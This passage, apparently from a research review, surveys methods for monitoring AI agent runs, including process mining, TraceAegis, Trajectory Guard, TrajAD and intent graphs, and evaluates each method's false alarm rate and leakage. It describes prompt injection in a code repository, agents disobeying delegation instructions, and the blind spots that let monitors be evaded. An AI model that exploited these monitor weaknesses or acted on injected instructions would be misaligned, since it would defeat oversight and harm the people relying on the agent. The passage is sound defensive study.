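They also simulated a monitor that watches a run in progress and raises an alarm when the agent repeats itself too much. On SWE-agent, it had an F1 of 0.904 and raised its alarms after 32 per cent of the run on average. However, 84.3 per cent of these runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run would have given a higher F1 of 0.914.

The paper reports a "lift" of 1.02 for the monitor. It doesn't define the term, but the value matches precision divided by the failure rate (85.9/84.3). An alarm therefore raised the probability that a run would fail only from 84.3 to 85.9 per cent. The figures are consistent with a test set of 400 runs, of which 337 failed. If so, the monitor flagged about 53 of the 63 successful runs. Lift was 1.27 on airline customer-service tasks, 1.00 on a second set of coding tasks and 0.95 on shop tasks, where flagged runs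 failed slightly less often than runs picked at random.

Stricter thresholds on repetition gave more useful alarms on SWE-agent but missed more failures:

| Alarm when the repetition score exceeds | Precision | Failures caught | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 1.02 |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 1.07 |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 1.13 |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 1.19 |

The lifts in this table are calculated by the same division. The strictest threshold caught about 38 failures with no false alarms, which would be good enough to stop failing runs automatically and save their remaining cost. But the test included only 63 successful runs, so the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 5 per cent.

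A threshold on repetition also has to suit the agent. Failed SWE-agent runs contained an average of 54.8 loops, compared with 25.3 in successful runs. But in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped more than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4), probably because exploring a website involves going back and forth.

An attacker who knows the usual order of steps can imitate it, and no baseline that checks only order will notice.

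### Comparing a run with whole sequences

Alignment compares the complete run with complete permitted sequences, whereas the graph considers only recent steps. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as the state of the art in conformance checking. A program looks for the permitted sequence closest to the run and matches the two step by step. Steps that appear in both add nothing to the distance between them. Each extra step in the run (a "log move") adds 1, as does each step missing from it (a "model move").

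Suppose the shop permits its three past sequences. One of the best alignments for the bad run is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | L | – | R | M |
| Permitted sequence | L | P | R | M |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The run has one mismatch, meaning one extra or missing step. To get a fitness score, the program divides the number of mismatches by the largest number possible and subtracts the result from 1. In the worst case, nothing matches, so all three steps of the run are extra and all three steps of the shortest permitted sequence, L P M, are missing. The fitness is 1 − 1/(3 + 3), or about 0.83.

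This improves on the similarity score described earlier, which gave the same score, 0.75, to L R M and the legitimate refusal L P M. The refusal is a permitted sequence, so its fitness is 1. The alignment also shows a reviewer that L R M is missing the policy check.

The explanation isn't always so helpful. In L R P M, the agent checks the policy after paying the refund. The closest permitted sequence is the refusal, so the program would report an unexpected refund, when the real problem is the late check.

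The score also depends on the length of the run. A run of 97 calls with one missing policy check would have a fitness of 0.99 if the shortest permitted sequence still had three calls. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) explain in *Computational Complexity of Alignments* that the cost of an error can vary with the activity, because some omissions matter much more than others. If a missing P cost 10 and every other error cost 1, the fitness of L R M would be 1 − 10/(3 + 12), or 0.33.

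The results of alignment depend on the model of permitted behaviour. If the shop aligned L R M with its directly-follows graph, it would find no deviation, because the graph permits that run. If the model permits only the three past sequences, alignment will penalise a harmless second lookup (L L P R M) as heavily as the missing check, so someone still has to decide which variations to allow.

Large models can also make alignment slow. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that finding the best alignment is NP-complete even for some basic types of model with parallel steps, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Finding it is much easier when only one step can be active at a time. Speed is not a problem for the refund agent, but a company with many agents working in parallel may have to accept approximate alignments.

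### What process mining has found in agent runs

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) at the software company SAP applied directly-follows graphs and conformance checking to a simulated coffee shop, where four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. The researchers first converted the traces into an event log, a table in which every row has a case, an activity and a time. They say platforms such as Phoenix show individual traces but don't put them in this form.

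Each conversation was treated as one case, which can create misleading sequences. If a customer orders a coffee and then complains about yesterday's, the log combines two tasks, and a graph learned from it would link them.

Eighteen practitioners produced 371 cases in a one-hour session, including some failures that the researchers had induced. The graph showed how often the agents handed work to each other. Comparing the cases with the specified process showed that the order agent had left out the step that calculates the total, and that the barista agent had skipped estimating the preparation time and then remade an item. In one group of similar orders, the barista agent estimated the time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4, and it completed the order either way. The counts show that the 4 cases are unusual, but a specification is needed to tell whether the estimate was required.

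When asked which insights were most valuable, 14 of the 18 participants chose these variants, 9 chose the agents' performance and 8 chose compliance, with more than one choice allowed. The answers suggest that practitioners want to see how agents vary. However, Vu and colleagues report no fault detection or false positive rates, and the participants made no real decisions with the results.

Fournier, Limonad and David, in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, examined how agents' behaviour varies when the input stays the same. They used CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, to make a calculator in which one agent breaks down an expression, another calculates and a third manages the other two. They ran it 290 times on 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5.

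The calculating agent sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input contained none. According to the logs, the language model had put parentheses around parts of the expression. More seriously, the manager called the arithmetic tools itself in most runs, although it was instructed to delegate work and not to call tools.

In most of these 290 runs, the manager disobeyed its instructions, so a baseline learned from them would treat disobedience as normal and might flag the runs in which it obeyed. Fournier and colleagues therefore compare each branch in the learned process with the agents' instructions. They call a branch intended if the instructions provide for it and unintended if it arises only from the model's randomness.

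The researchers used a language model for this comparison, and its answer in their example was only partly right. After a division, either the calculating agent or the manager might do the addition. The model matched this branch to an instruction about the order of arithmetic operations, which explains why addition comes after division but not why the manager sometimes does it. The researchers noticed this gap and concluded that the developer should explicitly give the manager an empty list of tools.

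They also calculate how many runs a developer needs to see a rare branch. If the agent takes a branch in a proportion p of runs, the probability of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even with 290 runs, there is about a 5 per cent chance of never seeing a branch that the agent takes in 1 per cent of runs. In *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), David, Mulian and colleagues later used differences between runs to correct the agents' instructions.

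### When a step may be missing only from the record

A policy check may have taken place even if it is missing from the trace. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes A-IDS, a method that distinguishes skipped steps from unrecorded ones. It records whether an expected event has a match and, separately, whether the sources that should have recorded the event were working at the time.

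For the expectation "the agent checks the policy before it pays", the results would be:

| What the shop finds | Were the sources working? | State |
|---|---|---|
| A policy check before the payment | Yes | Observed |
| No policy check | Yes | Unobserved |
| No policy check | No, or nobody knows | Unknown |
| Proof that the payment came first | Yes | Violated |

"Unobserved" means that the shop looked in the right places, with working equipment, and found no sign of the check. That justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the agent skipped the check. "Unknown" mainly means that someone should repair the tracing. If two sources disagree, A-IDS reports the conflict separately and normally leaves the state as "unknown".

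A-IDS also calculates the share of due expectations that it has observed, so a message that isn't due yet doesn't lower the share for a run in progress. If the run L R M has finished and the shop expected a lookup, a policy check and a message, the share is 2/3 whether the check is unobserved or unknown. Brömme therefore recommends reporting those states alongside the share.

Brömme also separates the strength of the evidence from the possible harm. This is sensible, because weak evidence of a £10,000 refund may need attention sooner than clear proof of a badly worded message. However, the proposal is conceptual, and he presents no detection results.

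### TraceAegis: learning order and content together

To catch cases like the clinic agent's wrong referral for foot pain, TraceAegis, the system built by Liu and colleagues, learns which details normally go with each sequence. It takes the tool calls, their results and their order from a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning. It works in five steps:

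1. Assign tool levels. Tools that appear early in past runs get a high level, and tools that appear in either order share one. In the clinic, the tool that looks up symptom keywords is at level 1, the tool that analyses the description is at level 2, and the departments are at level 3.
2. Split past runs into execution units. A run that goes through the first two tools and then visits two departments becomes two units, one for each department. TraceAegis can then recognise a new combination of departments if it has seen each one before.
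3. Learn the conditions. A language model extracts a rule from each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and combines similar ones into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. Check the structure of a new run. TraceAegis splits the run in the same way and flags it if any unit is new.
5. Check the meaning. If every unit is familiar, TraceAegis compares the details of the run with the learned conditions and flags any that don't fit.

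Splitting runs reduces false alarms, but it can discard a requirement that two steps occur together. The refund agent has called L and P in both orders, so they would share a level. TraceAegis would then probably split the usual refund, L P R M, into one unit that starts with L and another that starts with P. A run of L R M, which skips P, would match the unit that starts with L and pass the structural check. The check of meaning might still detect the missing P, but the learned conditions describe only the details of calls that are in the unit.

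### How well TraceAegis performed

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with two simulated agents, one for the clinic and one for purchasing at a car manufacturer. Each agent has 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs follow a new, malicious sequence of actions, and the other half follow a familiar sequence that doesn't suit the request.

With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The same model without TraceAegis scored 0.850 for the clinic and 0.842 for purchasing. (The paper's introduction swaps the TraceAegis scores, giving rounded figures of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for purchasing.) TraceAegis helped most with familiar sequences in the wrong context. In the clinic, it caught 148 of those 150 runs, while the model alone caught 113.

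The choice of language model matters. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the scores fell to 0.814 for the clinic and 0.739 for purchasing.

The DeepSeek results are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. If so, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the normal clinic runs and 7 per cent of the normal purchasing runs. Most runs in deployment are normal, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms there. If one clinic run in 100 were abnormal, about three in four alarms would be false.

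Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. These are the F1 scores for the clinic:

| Version | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| TraceAegis without tool levels | 0.756 | 0.499 |
| TraceAegis without learned conditions | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| Full TraceAegis | 0.965 | 0.948 |

Without tool levels, TraceAegis did worse than the language model alone, so a bad learned baseline can be worse than none. The paper explains this result with an example in which the model had to summarise whole runs. The model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one confused rule, and part of that rule left out the oncology visit.

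For a more realistic test, a technology company's security testers attacked a production system that searches software for vulnerabilities. Its agent normally follows five stages in a fixed order. In one attack, hidden instructions in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it verified its findings. They also replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection.

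TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks that changed the path of a run (94.3 per cent). This is good evidence that it can detect disruption to a fixed workflow, but a fixed workflow is the easiest kind of behaviour to learn. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for the company's ordinary runs, so the result doesn't show how much work the alarms would create.

### Can new runs invalidate an old pattern?

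TraceAegis assumes that new data can add or confirm relations between tools but never invalidate them. If A and B are two sets of runs, and Rel gives the relations learned from a set, the assumption is:

Rel(A ∪ B) ⊇ Rel(A) ∪ Rel(B)

The refund agent is a counterexample to the assumption. In the 90 runs that start with the lookup (L), the policy check (P) always comes straight after it, so TraceAegis would put P one level below L. The ten runs that start with P have the opposite order. Once TraceAegis has both sets, it moves the two tools to the same level, so P is no longer one level below L. Liu and colleagues also describe tool levels as constantly changing when new paths arrive, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption.

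The assumption is also risky in practice. If the shop's developers move the policy check inside the refund tool, a separate call to P is no longer necessary, and the old relation between P and R is out of date, however many past runs support it. A bad run in the training data causes the opposite problem, because it adds a link that later good runs can't remove.

The shop should therefore be able to delete relations as well as add them. The simplest way is to keep each reviewed run with its date and agent version, and rebuild the baseline from the runs that still apply.

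## How do statistical and neural models learn what a normal run looks like?

The order of tool calls shows whether a run took a familiar path, but not whether it was unusually slow or expensive, or whether the agent sent the customer a strange message. Statistical and neural models can use all of these signals, but each run must first be converted into a list of numbers, called features.

### Turning a run into numbers

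The simplest features are counts and durations. The trace of L R M, the refund with no policy check, gives three tool calls, 6.1 seconds, 4,190 tokens read and no errors. A program can also count each tool separately:

| Run | All calls | L | P | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L P R M, usual refund | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L P M, refusal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L R M, no policy check | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
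| L R P M, check after paying | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

L R M has as many calls as an ordinary refusal, but counting each type of call separately exposes it, because each of the 100 past runs contains exactly one policy check and L R M contains none. These counts ignore order, so L R P M looks identical to the usual refund. The graph of consecutive calls flagged L R P M but missed L R M, so the shop would benefit from using both methods.

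A program can represent messages, arguments and results as embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. Several of the studies below use a small off-the-shelf model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns a short text into 384 numbers. Embeddings should distinguish a customer message about holidays from one about refunds. They are probably much worse at distinguishing a £400 refund from a £40 one, since the two texts differ by one character, so amounts are better kept as plain numbers.

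### Normal runs only, or labelled faults?

A one-class detector learns only from runs that somebody has accepted as normal, and it scores a new run by its distance from them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use this distance:

z = √( (1/d) × Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Here d is the number of features and xᵢ is the new run's value for feature i. The mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of that feature come from the normal runs.

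Suppose the shop uses the four tool counts as features. L, P and M each appear exactly once in every past run, so their standard deviations are zero, and the shop has to set a minimum (say 0.1) to avoid dividing by zero. The usual refund then scores 0.3 and a refusal scores 0.8. L R M scores 5.0, a clear alarm, but the harmless double lookup L L P R M gets the same score.

A supervised detector learns from runs labelled good or bad. If the shop labelled enough double lookups as acceptable and enough skipped checks as faults, the detector could learn to ignore an extra L and flag a missing P. The shop would have to collect those labels, and the detector could still miss a fault unlike any in the labelled runs.

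*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised and one-class detectors on the same runs. The researchers collected OpenTelemetry traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and reduced each trace to 16 features covering tokens, timing, path, prompts and the model used. Their best supervised detector was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Their best one-class detector, SVDD, fits the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal runs and flags any run outside it.

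| Assistant and detector | Accuracy | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market, XGBoost | 98.0% | 97.0% | about 1 of 271 |
| Stock market, SVDD | 96.5% | 96.3% | about 9 of 271 |
| Research writing, XGBoost | 94.8% | 98.8% | about 6 of 49 |
| Research writing, SVDD | 89.6% | 97.7% | about 12 of 49 |

The last column, which follows from the paper's other figures, makes the one-class detector look worse than its accuracy does. On the research-writing assistant, SVDD flagged about a quarter of the good runs. The accuracy doesn't show this because most of the runs were bad. For example, 2,921 of the 4,725 stock-market runs were bad, so a detector that called every run bad would have an accuracy of 62 per cent. (The paper also gives the total as 4,275, but its two classes add up to 4,725.)

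The labels also made the task easier. A run counted as bad if it had an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. The features included the number of steps and the number of different steps, so a detector could work out much of the repetition rule from those two numbers. That rule would also count the harmless run L L P R M as bad.

XGBoost missed 13 bad stock-market runs, and SVDD also missed all 13. According to Pathak and colleagues, the hard runs to catch are short and stray from the expected path without repeating a step or causing an error. L R M is one such run.

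### A detector trained mostly on attacks

Supervised detectors need good examples of both normal behaviour and faults. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) fine-tuned a security language model with 8 billion parameters, training it further on new examples. The collection held 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the main training phase was so short that it covered only about 12,000 examples.

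Fine-tuning raised the model's score on a multiple-choice security test from 43 to 74 per cent. Del Rosario then asked it to classify 30 hand-labelled traces:

| Actual label | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 66.7 per cent, based on the 10 benign traces labelled malicious. If staff also had to check the traces labelled suspicious, they would check all 30. Ranking the traces by verdict gives an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

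Del Rosario estimates that 90 per cent of the training data concerned attacks, and concludes that the model had learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. The model labelled a routine report "data exfiltration" because the agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it. A longer prompt, which explained that most business workflows are benign and gave examples, changed none of the scores. One alternative prompt and 30 traces are too little evidence to prove Del Rosario's claim that prompting can't correct biased training, but the result is a good reason to include plenty of ordinary runs in the training data.

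### Trajectory Guard: from averages to sequences

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried two simpler ideas before building a neural detector.

Advani started from the hypothesis that a bad run is an outlier, averaged the embeddings of each run's steps, and ran three standard outlier detectors on the result. Their F1 scores were 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single strange step. In a run of 20 steps, it moves the average by only a twentieth of its own distance from normal. Naagarajan and Streif avoid this problem by scoring each run by its least normal step.

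Advani next supposed that a bad trajectory is one that doesn't suit its task. Fine-tuning the embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory raised F1 to about 0.82. But the method still didn't account for step order, and training on one trajectory format made it worse on another.

Trajectory Guard combines this matching with a model of the sequence. It has three parts:

- a small network that reduces the task's embedding from 384 numbers to 128;
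- an encoder that reads the embeddings of the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers;
- a decoder that tries to rebuild the original steps from those 128 numbers.

The encoder and decoder are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update a running summary. Training minimises the loss

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

with L_match = max(0, D(task, own trajectory) − D(task, another trajectory) + 1)

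where D is the distance between two lists of 128 numbers. L_match falls to zero once the task is closer to its own trajectory than to the other one by a margin of at least 1. L_rebuild is the mean squared error of the rebuilt steps, which should be higher for a sequence unlike those in training. On a validation set, matching alone had an F1 of 0.82, rebuilding alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

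The model learned from 5,752 good trajectories. To make bad ones for the test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good trajectories, such as closing the music app halfway through a music task. The model's F1 score was 0.88 on trajectories written as plain commands and 0.94 on those written as structured tool calls. Judging by its precision and recall, it flagged roughly 10 per cent of the good trajectories in the first format and 4 per cent in the second.

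Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, while three LLM judges took 557 to 735. The best judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95 on the combined test compared with Trajectory Guard's 0.92.

Advani also ran the model on two outside collections, where it caught 86 per cent of 3,802 attacked trajectories and 92 per cent of 184 failed ones. Neither collection contained good trajectories, so the results don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent on both.

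These tests provide little evidence about L R M, because GPT-5 made trajectories bad by adding steps, whereas the refund agent left one out. The added steps also made the bad trajectories longer, and a comparison with a detector that only counts steps would show how much the extra length helped detection. The matching part has another problem in a shop where nearly every task is a refund request. It would learn to separate each request from other customers' trajectories, even though most of those trajectories would suit the request just as well.

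Trajectory Guard isn't completely free of labels either, because Advani set the alarm threshold on a validation set that included GPT-5's faults.

### TrajAD: naming the faulty step

A flagged run is easier to review if the detector also shows where it went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a model to do both. (This is a different team from the one behind TraceAegis.)

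They began with good trajectories from 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. They damaged one step in each trajectory, then had a strong language model continue the run from there. The damage was an error that makes the task fail, a pointless detour, or a reason to stop that the agent ignores. Because they chose which step to damage, they knew its position without manual labelling. People who reviewed 500 samples agreed with the type of fault in 96.2 per cent of cases and with its position in 94.5 per cent.

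The process produced 31,742 faulty trajectories, each paired with its original. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to classify trajectories as normal or faulty and identify the first bad step in each faulty one.

| | Detection, F1 | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

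A fault counted as located only if the model gave the right step number and a description that roughly matched the true one. The team added the description because models had scored about 71.5 per cent on the number alone, often by guessing. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar problem in other tests of this kind. In three sets of runs where most agents had given up, a rule that always picked the last step as the faulty one was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time.

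TrajAD's ability to detect faults carried over to a new field better than its ability to locate them. When it was trained without the simulated physical tasks, its F1 for detection on those tasks was 83.1 per cent, compared with 83.8 when they were included, but the share of faults it located fell from 52.5 to 38.3 per cent. However, the same process had generated the faults in every field, so TrajAD may partly have learned to recognise text that a language model wrote to continue a damaged run.

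*OpenClawBench* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned detector with 12 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4, which had no such training, on runs from every agent model tested. The detector identifies the type of fault but not the step where it occurred. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) tries to find the step without labelled faults, by looking for where the agent's internal state departs from the pattern of successful runs.

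TrajAD is meant to check a run at regular intervals, stop it when something is wrong, and return to the step before the fault. That could work well for an agent that edits files. The refund agent can't roll back a payment, so the shop would need a check before every R.

### What the text of the tool calls adds

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much a detector gains from reading the contents of tool calls. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 benign runs and 3,797 attacked runs across 80 tasks. The attacks changed a tool call's arguments, its result, or both.

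Zavrak described each call using metadata and content features. The metadata were the tool's name, the length of the result and a hash of the arguments, a number that can reveal repeated text but not its meaning. The content features were embeddings of the arguments and the result, totalling 768 numbers per call.

| Features | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network | 0.640 |
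| Content | Three graph neural networks | 0.891–0.917 |
| Content | Neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| Content, pooled over the run | Logistic regression | 0.917 |
| Content, pooled over the run | XGBoost | 0.975 |

A graph neural network passes information between linked calls, such as consecutive ones. The links added little here, and the decision trees did better than every neural network. XGBoost caught 92.7 per cent of the attacks and flagged 7.1 per cent of the benign runs. Metadata helped little in detecting attacks because the attacks mostly changed the text, not the choice of tools. If an attacker changes a tool's answer from "false" to "true", the agent may still make the same calls.

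XGBoost worked with Zavrak's pooled embeddings, which combine the average and highest value of each dimension, although Advani found that averaged embeddings don't work. Labels probably explain the difference. XGBoost was trained on labelled attacks and could find the few dimensions that mattered, while an outlier detector has no labels to identify them. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same data.

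In one test, a graph neural network caught 87 per cent of the attacks that changed both arguments and results, and 82 per cent of those that changed only results. It caught only 37 per cent (21 of 57) of those that changed only arguments. This weakness matters for the refund shop, because the amount and the order number are arguments.

Zavrak's second dataset, ATBench, was harder. Its runs usually have only two or three tool calls, and the attacks are subtler. The two tree methods had AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.784, and the better one flagged 21 per cent of the safe runs.

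Zavrak also tested whether a network would need fewer labels after pretraining on benign runs alone. With a tenth of the labels on RAS-Eval, the AUROC was 0.686 with pretraining and 0.800 without it.

### Has the detector learned the attack, the task or the model?

A detector can score highly because of an incidental difference between the good and bad runs in one dataset. Leakage occurs when information about the test runs reaches the detector during training.

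If Zavrak split the RAS-Eval runs at random, runs of the same task ended up in both training and testing. A detector could then memorise which tools belonged to which task, and which tasks were usually under attack. To prevent this, Zavrak put all the runs of a task on the same side of the split:

| Features | Random split | Split by task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
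| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

With a random split, the metadata detector would have looked good enough to deploy. The gap is too large to ignore, although its exact size is uncertain because the task-based metadata score varied a lot across three repetitions.

This casts doubt on the earlier results too. Pathak and colleagues ran each stock-market prompt with three system prompts and three models, producing up to nine runs per prompt. They describe a 70-15-15 split but don't mention keeping runs of the same prompt together. If they split at random, nearly every test run had another run of the same prompt in the training data. TrajAD's test set is a tenth of the samples from each task, so the original version of a faulty test trajectory could easily have been in the training data.

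The detector might also be separating runs by the language model behind the agent. In RAS-Eval, the benign runs come from eight models, but every attacked run comes from one, glm-4-flash. If glm-4-flash produced an eighth of the benign runs, a detector that flagged every run from that model would have an AUROC of about 0.94, which is higher than any of Zavrak's neural networks in the table above.

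Zavrak tested whether metadata could identify glm-4-flash among the benign runs, and it could not (AUROC 0.41). But the best detectors use text embeddings, which Zavrak acknowledges could still reveal the model's style. Other research makes this plausible. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) found that a website can identify the model behind a browsing agent from its clicks, scrolls and key presses. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks by AI agents, describes earlier methods that recognise a model from how it solves test tasks or repairs a failed tool call.

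The results for different attacks suggest that the detector responds at least partly to the changes an attacker made. It caught 87 per cent of one type of attack and 37 per cent of another, whereas a detector that recognised only glm-4-flash would catch all types equally well, because that model produced them all. But 0.975 may still overstate how well the detector would do if good and bad runs came from the same model. Several hundred benign runs from glm-4-flash would be enough to test this, but the current dataset has too few.

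Changing the model can also break a one-class detector. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on healthy runs of one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it flagged 75 per cent of the second model's healthy runs. Retraining it on healthy runs of the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

New tools and new sources of data cause similar trouble. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, so none did better than chance. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when it was trained and tested on AgentDojo. Within each benchmark, superficial text such as a fixed attack phrase was enough to separate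 good runs from bad.

Abbasi and colleagues also varied the share of tool calls that used tools seen in training. Below about 50 per cent, the detectors that had been better became worse, because they had not learned to handle the inputs that unseen tools produced. If the shop added a tool for issuing vouchers, its detector might respond to that tool almost at random. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this problem. The researchers tested their own detectors and one rebuilt from a published design, so the drop could be smaller for other systems.

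One option is to keep a separate detector for each kind of agent. *TripletAD* (2026), which uses few labels to locate errors in embeddings, found that a detector trained on two kinds of agent was less accurate on household tasks than one trained on those tasks alone. The same was true of every other method in the comparison.

### Do detectors find faults that nobody planted?

Most of these studies tested faults that researchers or language models had made:

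| Study | Labels needed | When it checks | Faults in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Normal runs for SVDD, faults as well for XGBoost | After the run | Agents' own mistakes, some with deliberately poor prompts |
| Del Rosario | Attacks and benign runs | After the run in the test | Synthetic attacks |
| Advani | Good trajectories, and faults to set the threshold | Once the whole trajectory is available | Steps added by GPT-5, staged attacks and logged failures |
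| TrajAD | Faults and their positions | Designed for use during the run | Damaged steps continued by a language model |
| Zavrak | Attacks and benign runs | After the run | Staged attacks |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Successful runs | After the run in the test | Agents' own mistakes |
| Dubey | Healthy runs | During the run | Planted faults and a few natural ones |

Faults that researchers inject deliberately are reliably labelled, but they can be easier to detect than natural ones. Naagarajan and Streif tested one-class detectors on 64 successes and 596 naturally occurring failures of an agent that served simulated airline and shop customers. In most of the failures, the agent gave up early and politely handed the customer to a human.

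| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the conversation | 0.551 |
| Length of the conversation | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| The model's internal activations | 0.787 |

The embedding did worse than counting steps, because a polite failure reads much like a success. Its AUROC also depended on which language model played the customer. It was 0.805 with GPT-4o and 0.547 with a local open model. Tests with simulated customers may therefore be a poor guide to how well an embedding-based detector would work with the shop's real customers.

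Activations are the numbers inside a model as it computes its next action. They were the best signal, but an organisation can record them only if it runs the model itself. Their AUROC also fell to 0.624 when the failure left no tool error.

Dubey tested a monitor on both planted and natural failures. The monitor predicts the features of each step from the steps before it and raises an alarm when its prediction errors accumulate. Scoring a step takes less than a millisecond, so the monitor can run alongside the agent. It caught between 48 and 100 per cent of planted loops, depending on the dataset. On natural failures, without retraining, its AUROC was 0.31 to 0.42, so it tended to rank failed runs as healthier than successful ones. There were few natural failures, and the monitor might do better on a larger set.

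Dubey then compared the monitor with two fixed checks on the same runs. One check used the tool results to recalculate the total the agent reported, and the other confirmed that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96 per cent of the failures and flagged none of 63 good runs, while the monitor caught 54 per cent of the failures and flagged 17 per cent of the good runs. The check for required calls would also catch L R M if the shop had listed the policy check as required for a refund.

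## How can a baseline take account of the task the agent was given?

Suppose an AI agent in an office has handled 100 requests. Five were about salaries, and the agent read the payroll file only for those five. A single baseline for all requests gives that action a probability of 5 per cent. If the company flags actions this rare, it flags all five legitimate reads. If it doesn't, it also accepts a payroll read while the agent is booking a meeting room. Sorting the requests by task removes the problem, because the agent read the file in all 5 salary requests and in none of the other 95.

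The refund shop has the same difficulty. A customer asks only when order 7731 will arrive, but the agent runs L P R M and issues a refund the customer never asked for. The run passes both the sequence counts and the written rule, because L P R M is the shop's most common sequence and the policy check comes before the payment.

A simple count estimates P(aₜ), the probability of an action. A Markov chain estimates P(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history, although it uses only the last call or two. A task-conditioned baseline estimates

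P(aₜ | hₜ, G, u)

where G is the task and u is the user. Few agents have enough past runs to estimate this by counting, since customers word nearly every request differently. Trajectory Guard learns from examples which trajectories suit which tasks. Most of the methods below instead have a language model work out what to expect from the request.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that an agent's permissions have to be set at run time because they depend on what the agent is asked to do. An ordinary app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can fix its permissions at installation. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposed having a language model write a policy for each task and enforcing the policy with ordinary code.

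### Intent graphs

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, turns each request into an intent graph. Each node is a goal, with the tools the agent may use for it and any conditions on their arguments. An arrow from one goal to another means that the first must come before the second. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes the graph before the agent starts. It reads the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of all the tools, but no tool results. An attacker who hides instructions in a document therefore can't add anything to the graph.
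2. For each call, a program checks that the tool is in the graph and that the earlier goals are complete. If not, it blocks the call.
3. The program checks the arguments and flags any that break a condition. For example, the request may name the only permitted recipient.
4. It also blocks calls that would open the way to administrative powers, and flags calls that reuse text from a call that failed a check in the last 30 seconds.
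5. A reasoning model reviews the blocked and flagged calls. It sees the request, the graph and the earlier calls, but again no tool results. It either allows the call or keeps the flag.

The program takes about 6 microseconds per call, and the reasoning model takes about 3.6 seconds. A variant of the method skips the checks for tools that only read the user's own data, because reading does no harm until the agent sends or changes something. The checks still apply to fetching a web page, since the address can carry data out.

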